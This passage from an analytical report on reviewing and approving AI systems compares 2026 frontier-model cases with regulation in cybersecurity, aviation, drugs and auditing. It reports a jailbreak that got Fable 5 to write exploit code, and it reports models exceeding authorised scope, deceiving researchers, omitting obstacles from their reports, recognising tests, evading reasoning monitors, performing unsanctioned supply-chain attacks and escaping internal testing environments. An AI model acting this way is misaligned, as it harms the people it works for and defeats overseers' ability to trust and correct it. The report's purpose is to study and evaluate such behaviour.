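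The exceptions are the weaker part of the 2012 process. "The next release" might be a month or several years away, and the product stays in use with its fault until then. Microsoft's more recent *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* calls for each exception to have a reason, short-term protection, a repair plan and an expiry date. It also notes that exceptions do not always come from carelessness. When a company raises its security standard, teams that met the old one need time to catch up. AI reviewers will often face this situation, because their standards are new and likely to rise.

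Microsoft's guidance shows how such a process can work, but not how well, because it gives no figures on how many exceptions teams closed on time.

### The case against outside approval

Research on software teams gives some reason to be wary of outside approval. In 2019, DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now part of Google, reported on its survey of people who build and run software. Organisations that required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, meaning they released software rarely and recovered slowly from failures. DORA found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with fewer failed changes. It recommended that colleagues review changes during development, supported by automated tests, an approach close to Facebook's with Infer.

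The finding deserves attention, but it can't show that approval boards cause poor performance. The respondents chose to take part and described their own organisations. A company may also set up a board because its software was already unreliable. DORA counted a change as failed only if it disrupted the service or needed an urgent fix, so a change that introduced an undiscovered vulnerability would count as a success. This measure leaves a large gap for a reviewer worried about rare and serious harm.

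These boards also tend to examine changes less closely than Microsoft's advisers do. A board may approve a long list of changes in one meeting, relying on summaries by people who know the code far better. A Microsoft adviser spends days or weeks on one product and can ask the team to run more tests. DORA's result is a good argument against approval by people who have not examined the system, but it is much weaker evidence about reviewers who test the system and explain what is wrong with it.

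### Conditional approval with a deadline

The US defence department has detailed rules for approving suppliers that still have faults to repair. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that handle government information for defence contracts. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information generally need Level 2, which has 110 security requirements. Some may assess themselves, while others need an accredited outside assessor. Under the programme's rule, which took effect in December 2024, wider use of outside assessors was due to begin on 10 November 2026.

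A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it fails to meet. It can receive conditional status if it has at least 88 points left and the rule lets it postpone every requirement it missed. It can postpone only requirements worth one point, with one exception for partly adequate encryption. A written security plan and some one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors, must be in place from the start.

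These limits matter more than the total score. A company that misses 22 minor requirements, such as locking idle screens, scores 88 and can receive conditional status. Another company that misses only the requirement to limit access to authorised users scores 105 but receives no status, because that requirement is worth five points.

A company with conditional status has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements and pass a second assessment of them. If it misses the deadline, its status expires and it cannot win new contracts that require Level 2. Outside certification is too new for anyone to know how many companies will finish on time.

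A reviewer of AI tools could copy this structure. The reviewer could let the X-ray company write a clearer user manual later, but a high total score should not make up for missing 30 of 100 collapsed lungs on images from portable machines. If the company gets time to repair that fault, the hospital should use the tool only on images from fixed machines until the repair is done, because a deadline alone would not protect patients.

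FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, is about to use a similar deadline. FedRAMP (2026) announced in June that providers must follow new rules on finding and repairing vulnerabilities from 7 December 2026. A provider that does not yet follow them can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. All agencies receive notice of the plan, so those carrying the risk can decide whether to keep using the service. FedRAMP had planned to give providers until January 2028, but brought the date forward when the government tightened its own deadlines.

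Those deadlines come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Since 2021, CISA has kept a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited and told civilian federal agencies how quickly to fix them. CISA (2026) replaced the original directive on 10 June, partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on systems that lack it.

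The time limit now depends on whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Agencies have three days in the most dangerous cases, according to Smith (2026) in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. In other cases they may have up to 60 days or be able to wait for the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. An agency can gain time by disconnecting a machine from the internet. In some cases it must also check for attackers who have already got in, because fixing the vulnerability doesn't remove them.

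Figures on compliance are encouraging but incomplete. The Record quotes a CISA official telling Congress that the agency had directed the repair of more than 12 million instances of these vulnerabilities in two years. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the original directive set deadlines for repairs and required agencies to report their progress, but did not penalise those that were late. Having to report may have been enough to make many agencies comply. However, the 12 million figure does not show how many repairs were late or how many vulnerabilities remained.

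CISA also advises operators of critical infrastructure, most of whom it can't order to fix anything. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the time they took to fix the most severe known exploited vulnerabilities fell by 50% over two years. This suggests that scanning and advice can work without orders, although there was no comparison group and the organisations had chosen to enrol.

A reviewer still has to act when a deadline passes, and drug regulators have sometimes let companies leave approval conditions unmet for years. CMMC and FedRAMP reduce this risk by making expiry or revocation the stated result of a missed deadline. An official who wants to allow more time then has to make a visible exception and can't simply put off a decision to revoke.

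### Faults without a line number

Distefano and colleagues give an example of a precise software finding. Infer reported that line 2780 of a file in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used a value that could be missing. A programmer could read the report, see how the problem arose and add a check for the missing value. They could then run Infer again to see whether the warning had gone.

Most faults in an AI model have no equivalent of line 2780. The model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and its developer usually can't identify the ones responsible for a mistake. The reviewer of the X-ray tool can list the images it misread. The company can then reasonably guess that the tool needs more training images from portable machines, but it can confirm this only by retraining and retesting the tool. Retraining might also make the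 tool worse on images it used to read correctly, so the second test has to cover more than the original finding.

Checking the repair takes more work too. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 1,000 conversations. To be 95% confident that a repair has brought the rate below that, a reviewer would need about 3,000 new conversations with no failures. Someone has to write those conversations and judge the answers. Even 3,000 ordinary conversations are little help in predicting what attackers will find if they search for wording that makes the model misbehave.

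People who set deadlines for software fixes also tend to assume that a repair exists. An agency with three days to act can often install an update that its supplier has already written. But nobody yet knows how to make a language model resist every attempt to trick it. If a reviewer approved a model on condition that the developer solve this within 180 days, the reviewer would probably then have to choose between extending the approval and revoking it after people had come to rely on it.

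For faults of this kind, the reviewer should set conditions the developer knows how to meet, such as limits on users or features, and keep them in place until the developer has evidence that a repair works, however long that takes. Other faults in AI products are ordinary software faults, such as giving an assistant permission to delete files it only needs to read. The reviewer can say where these faults are, explain how to repair them and set a deadline.

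## Refusing a frontier model and letting it back: the cases of 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted a frontier model three days after its release, then allowed it back 18 days later, after the developer had strengthened a safeguard. OpenAI withheld one of its own models in September, and Anthropic postponed one in November. These are the closest cases yet to a pass-fail decision on a leading AI model. Most of what outsiders know about the repairs comes from the companies that made them.

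### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

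On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the ban would also have covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including American customers.

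Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June the government approved its return to a set of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

Mythos 5 returned earlier than Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it. The safety of Fable 5 depended on how well its safeguards worked against strangers. Limiting the users let the government restore part of the benefit before it had settled the question about Fable 5's safeguard. It could have done so sooner, since the Amazon report concerned Fable 5. The refusal also harmed safety, because for two weeks the order kept a defensive tool from the people who were using it to find and repair vulnerabilities.

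The government may have tried persuasion first. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, officials escalated straight from requests to a measure that took two products off the market. Anthropic's account includes no list of conditions for restoring them.

### What the new classifier repaired

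Fable 5's safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Many requests are hard to judge. Someone who asks for a program's vulnerabilities may own it or be planning to attack it. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block these ambiguous requests. It also has them block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

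A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The mildest jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin, others unlock one harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks unlock a wide range of them. Anthropic put the Amazon finding in the mildest group and knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 when it brought the model back.

Working with the government, the company trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

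The 99% figure would be less reassuring if those answers were useful. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. But someone who sent dozens of blocked requests might attract attention, because Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse.

Anthropic concedes that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no figure. When attackers are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 came from an attacker and the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the rest, it would block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one it could catch.

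This may well be a real fix if the fault was that users could get this particular behaviour out of Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier targets the behaviour itself, so it should also work against other ways of asking for the same thing. But the published figure covers only the technique in the report, so it is equivalent to repeating the old test.

The government's broader fear was that hostile users could get past the safeguards and reach the model's hacking abilities. Another classifier is at best a small part of a fix, because the underlying model has the same abilities as before. In the X-ray example, this is like adding a filter that sends images from portable machines to a radiologist instead of teaching the tool to read them. Patients would be safer as long as the filter recognised those images, but the tool would be no better at finding collapsed lungs.

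A guard of this kind may be the best available repair, since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A reviewer can still measure how much a guard helps. The reviewer could tell new testers which behaviour to elicit, withhold the Amazon technique, and count how many hours they need to elicit it with the old classifiers and with the new ones.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre at the US Department of Commerce, may have done something similar. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". An outside test is much stronger evidence than the company's own word, but this account comes from the company and includes no scores. It also gives both sets of safeguards the same praise, so it doesn't show how much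 the repair added. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the order is harder to justify.

### The argument from weaker models

Anthropic's main defence was that less capable models could produce what the Amazon researchers had obtained. It gave the same problems to such models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tried eight other models, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the code that showed how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities.

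This is a good argument about the harm from the reported answers. An attacker who could get the same help elsewhere gains almost nothing from Fable 5 and would lose almost nothing if it were withdrawn. The argument also fits the general point that a reviewer should compare a system with what people would use in its place.

The argument is weaker when applied to the safeguard. A jailbreak shows that a safeguard has a gap, and the first answers someone gets through it may not be the most harmful ones available. Other models' safeguards also had fewer dangerous abilities to block, since Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed none of these unique abilities. That claim deserves weight, but it rests on work that the company, the government and Amazon did over the following two weeks,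 so officials could hardly have known it on 12 June.

A short stop was therefore defensible given what the government knew, even if the fault turned out to be minor. Stopping all use for more than two weeks is harder to defend. Officials could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model while they investigated, leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. Anthropic already had the means to do this, because the new classifier sends the requests it blocks to an older model.

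The government's stated reasons also went beyond the jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That wording could describe a technical repair or a political settlement. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Nothing in the public record shows that this dispute led to the order. But when a reviewer is already in conflict with an applicant and publishes neither its findings nor its conditions, outsiders can't rule out that the reviewer is punishing the applicant for something else.

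### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do as much | It greatly speeds up even experts |
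| Breadth | It works only for narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known online |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on capability gain and breadth. A shared scale would have helped both sides in June, because they would at least have been arguing about the same four criteria. It could also help a developer decide which reports to handle first.

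The outline includes no method for combining the four scores, and averaging them could be dangerous. A jailbreak that helped a skilled attacker shut down a power grid might score very high on capability gain and low on everything else. The scale needs a rule like the one the US defence department applies to its suppliers, so that low scores elsewhere cannot offset the worst kinds of harm.

The proposal also needs instructions for each level. Anthropic promises to start deploying protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A reviewer would want the strongest response to begin well before that. The proposal doesn't give a score at which a developer should restrict or withdraw the model, which was the question in June.

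When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, share new safeguards for officials to test, and assign staff to work with government testers. Some of this continues nearly two years of cooperation. The company also had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Bove notes, investors would not like the risk that the government might switch off its models again. The order's largest effect may have been on how Anthropic prepares its next release.

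### GPT-5.6 Sol and selected customers

OpenAI had an easier time with the staged launch of GPT-5.6, which went first to selected partners at the government's request. Nobody lost a tool they already relied on. The arrangement resembled a conditional approval, except that the government did not name a fault for OpenAI to fix.

Selecting customers is a sensible precaution against misuse, because a reviewer can exclude people who might want to attack someone. It does much less about a model that does harm without being asked. The Hugging Face hack later prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. Without the safeguards of the public product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. A trustworthy customer who gave it a hard task would have faced the same tendency as anyone else, except where the safeguards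 caught it.

The 48% appears on OpenAI's launch page for the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0% on the same test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch, dated 3 September, reports a smaller improvement in a broader simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. There, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was worthwhile and apparently came without any refusal, but the broader result suggests that the repair was incomplete.

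The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a change in the opposite direction when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software or services that the real target depends on. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the tests. AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation in a world that other AI models simulated, so nothing it did could affect real systems.

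The two results are compatible, because AISI used different scenarios from OpenAI's and switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt. Still, anyone who had read only the 0% result would have thought the problem was gone. OpenAI's model passed the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face hack, but testers with different cases found that a closely related fault had become more common. This is the best example from 2026 of why a reviewer should use tests that the applicant didn't write.

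The case also shows the limit of testing without the power to block a release. AISI examined the model beforehand but published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began selling it.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had intended to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human assistance. During internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

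Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go further than asked without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported the actions it had taken.

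These two faults are worse together. If an assistant deletes files without permission and then reports it, the user can restore them and take away its access. If it doesn't report the deletion, the user may go on trusting it. A model designed to work for longer without human help also gives people fewer chances to notice.

OpenAI deserves credit for taking its tests seriously enough to give up a launch over such results. The decision also answers, at least in this case, the complaint that an internal safety team can never stop a product. OpenAI appears to have required that a new model be no less safe than the last one. That standard is easy to understand and hard to argue with, but how much safety it ensures depends on how safe the last model was.

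### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

Fifty days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports the tests run for the release and the risks found. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) comments on each of the card's main findings.

On most alignment tests, particularly those of long tasks with tools, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. If those tests include the one for authorised scope, GPT-6.2 Astra reversed the decline seen in GPT-6.1 Astra. Both models did worse on honesty, as they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, an assistant might say it has finished a program without mentioning that one part never ran.

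OpenAI withheld one model partly because of how it reported its actions, then released another that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting on its work. The two tests may differ, and the released model's decline may have been much smaller. But the card's headline comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not the withheld model, so they don't show how much OpenAI fixed in those 50 days. The company could show this by publishing all three models' scores on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

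OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to jailbreak in some ways. It responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz thinks solved part of the problem.

All the scores are harder to interpret because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use. For example, a model that misbehaves in 4% of real tasks, but recognises half of all tests and never misbehaves in those, would score 2%. If its successor misbehaved in 8% of real tasks but recognised three-quarters of tests, it would also score 2%. These numbers are invented, and a model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour, but the example shows how an unchanged score can hide a real decline. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading in this way, and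 takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

The signs are hard to count. In a revision to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI explained that it currently measures a model's reasoning about how it is graded or monitored only where the model writes that reasoning down. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. A reviewer who relied on that reasoning to detect deception would have a less reliable method for the new model than for the old one. A careful buyer might reasonably tell OpenAI that they would trust the scores more if they came with evidence from ordinary use.

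### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing its latest model by six weeks. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes him explaining that the classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company was also worried that the model might take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Anthropic will use the delay to strengthen the safeguards, and Amodei said it could wait longer if progress by January was not good enough.

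This is a better order of events than in June. Anthropic found the weakness before release, so no customer has to give up a model they are using. The January date is set for a new decision, so the model won't go on sale automatically. But Johnson's account gives no measure of how good the classifiers have to be, so in January outsiders will have to take Anthropic's word that the safeguards meet a standard only Anthropic knows.

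The company also limited its own employees' use of the model. This matters because refusing a public release does not restrict a model already in use inside the company. During the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got out of internal testing environments, and some broke into real systems. A review just before release comes too late to catch a fault like that. OpenAI had drawn a similar lesson by September, when it said it now required models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

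Amodei describes such delays as costly and suggests that Anthropic would not delay alone while competitors moved ahead. He hopes its example will put pressure on other companies, but he also wants a law letting a federal centre decide when developers must pause. His reasoning is sound, because a company that delays alone bears the whole cost and may lose customers to a rival with weaker safeguards. If every company has to meet the same standard, none gains by skipping the repair.

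### Whether the stops made the models safer

The order of 12 June clearly made the work more urgent. In 18 days, Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the report, and Anthropic trained a new classifier. Everyone at the company had a reason to finish because two products were off the market. The six-week delay helps the company's safeguard researchers in the same way, because the launch can't go ahead until they are satisfied.

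Companies also do this work when nobody has stopped them from offering a model. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on its safeguards. OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-6 Astra and reported large improvements without withholding the model first. Perhaps Anthropic would have trained the same classifier in the same time with Fable 5 still on sale. No similar company received the Amazon report without the order, so there is no case to compare with Anthropic's.

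The known cases are also a skewed sample, because they include only refusals that became public. OpenAI did not confirm that it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra until the Wall Street Journal reported it. Other developers may have shelved models without telling anyone, or released models despite equally bad results.

Anthropic could produce a rough comparison. It has opened a programme for possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report faults. It could publish how severe each jailbreak was, how long the repair took and whether the repair held when new testers tried other routes to the same behaviour. Most of these repairs will happen while the model stays on sale. If they were as quick and thorough as the one in June, for jailbreaks of similar severity, the case for suspending a model over such a small fault would be weak. If they took months, or failed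 against the first new variation, the government would have some evidence that a suspension achieves what a report alone does not.

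## Keeping the adviser independent of the applicant

In June 2026 the US government worked with Anthropic on the repair to Fable 5 and then decided whether the model could return. Combining the two jobs is convenient because the people who help with a repair know it best, but they also have a reason to hope that it worked.

Suppose an official at the regulator has spent six months helping the X-ray company plan its new collection of images. The retrained tool misses 15 of 100 collapsed lungs on images from portable machines, half as many as before. Failing the tool would mean admitting that the plan fell short and disappointing engineers the official speaks to every week. Most of what the official knows about the tool came from those engineers, who chose which results to show. The official may also hope to work in the industry one day, and only a few companies make such tools. These pressures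 could make 15 misses seem acceptable to the official even if nobody offers a bribe.

Job prospects can influence a reviewer's decisions without any explicit deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them.

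### Capture or honest agreement

A reviewer who agrees with an applicant may simply have found that the applicant is right. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people allege capture too easily, often because they dislike a decision. They ask an accuser to establish three things:

- what the public interest required, in enough detail for others to dispute it
- that the regulator's policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
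- that the industry deliberately sought the change and could plausibly have brought it about.

If the official passes the X-ray tool because radiologists also miss 15 in 100 on such images, the decision may be sound, even though the company wanted it. It would look more like capture if the regulator had required other companies to miss no more than 5 in 100 and dropped the requirement after this company lobbied against it.

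This standard is better suited to making accusations than to designing a review. If an official became lenient out of friendship, without any effort by the company, the case would not meet the standard, but patients would face the same risk. A reviewer should guard against such leniency without waiting for proof of intent.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its certification work. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Since 2009 Boeing itself had chosen who filled the role, and those employees reported to Boeing managers.

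Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from a single sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the program act at lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

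*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) shows how the FAA's representatives inside Boeing contributed to this. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the representatives knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. In 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have brought more scrutiny and more pilot training. One of the representatives agreed to this.

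The representatives owed the FAA an honest judgement but depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of those who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of complaining.

Other causes had little to do with delegation. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus, and had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. Its engineers let a powerful program depend on one sensor. On the plane that crashed in 2018, a repair shop had miscalibrated that sensor. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements, although a jury later acquitted the one pilot who stood trial. An entirely independent engineer given the same misleading description might have made the same mistake.

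Deception is different from capture, because a deceived regulator is still trying to serve the public. The committee's better evidence of capture is the dispute over the plane's rudder cables. FAA engineers wanted more protection for the cables in case an engine broke apart, but FAA managers overruled them after Boeing objected.

Congress kept delegation when it changed the law in December 2020, because the FAA could hardly hire enough engineers to do without it. The FAA must now approve each representative Boeing selects, and the law forbids Boeing from interfering with their work. An AI company's internal safety team can likewise do most of the testing, but an outside reviewer needs a way to hear from the team's members directly.

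### The drug regulator and Biogen

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When Biogen analysed the complete data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. Biogen and the FDA then set up a working group to make sense of the results.

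Two House committees investigated what followed and published *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* in December 2022. Investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in 12 months. The true number may be higher, because FDA staff did not fully record their informal contacts. Staff also spent months writing a briefing document with Biogen for the agency's outside advisers. The FDA's statisticians disagreed with the document's favourable reading of the trials.

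The advisers voted on whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain. The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, under a procedure that allows early approval on partial evidence.

An internal FDA review that the committees obtained was more favourable to the agency. It found the contacts with Biogen before the application appropriate in the circumstances. But it also found that the collaboration had exceeded the norm in some respects, and it criticised the use of a joint briefing document when the FDA's own experts disagreed.

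The case that close contact distorted the presentation of the evidence is strong. Advisers who needed an independent account of two conflicting trials received one that the applicant had helped to write. It is much harder to show that the contact caused the approval, because patients had waited since 2003 for a new Alzheimer's drug and their organisations lobbied hard. Senior FDA officials from outside the office that had worked with Biogen also supported early approval. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Biogen's intent is clear but its effect on the final decision is not.

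Two contradictory trials gave the FDA good reason to meet with Biogen often and ask many questions. But the agency should have recorded the answers and written its own account of them.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept this system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

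Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the factories' readings vary), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories. This evidence is unusually good because the researchers measured emissions themselves instead of relying on the auditors' reports.

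Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the old system evidently led competent people to lie. But the experiment changed several things together, so it can't show whether random assignment, pooled payment or rechecking mattered most. The regulator could also close factories that polluted heavily, which gave owners a reason to care about an honest report. Honest audits might have changed much less if no one could have acted on them.

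Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found signs of a similar problem in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, a study of nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories supplying international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had visited the factory before, and when the factory rather than the brand paid for the audit. Better-trained teams reported more violations. Nobody assigned the auditors at random or checked what they had missed, so some factories may have improved between visits, but the pattern is consistent with familiarity making auditors more lenient.

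*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) reports a survey of Australian nursing home inspectors that measured three attitudes that might indicate capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with a home's difficulties in meeting the standards, and reluctance to be tough. The three were only weakly related, which suggests that capture is not a single condition. An inspector could, for example, sympathise with a manager's staffing problems and still insist on a repair.

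Makkai and Braithwaite also found little evidence that movement between the industry and the inspectorate explained soft attitudes. They concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on an inspector's career, and that a ban on hiring from the industry would probably do more harm than good. Their study covered one inspectorate and relied heavily on inspectors' self-reports. But an AI regulator that refused to hire anyone from a leading laboratory would find few candidates who could test a frontier model.

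### Testers who need permission

The UK AI Security Institute depends on developers for access to their models, though not for money. In early September, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic released three more models that the institute had reportedly not tested. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to wait until US officials had examined the models.

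By 12 October the White House had reversed the request, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement was permanent, Narayan said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed", according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

The institute had not favoured the developers, so this was not capture. It published its unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after the Politico report. But a tester that can lose access for reasons unrelated to its work has an incentive to avoid giving anyone a further reason to withdraw it. A legal right to test models sold in Britain would largely remove this pressure, though it might lead some companies to delay their British launches.

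METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and says it takes no funding from frontier laboratories, has been unusually open about the same pressure. In a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it examined whether AI agents inside the companies could run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any editor might cut such a claim, but a tester that needs to return next year may judge more of its criticisms too hard to defend and leave them out.

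METR's later work on Anthropic took place under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

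| METR's work | What companies could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February–March | Withdraw silently or redact their own non-public information, but not veto the report | Four companies took part; METR lost some supporting detail |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | Veto or redact the review | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR changed no conclusions |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

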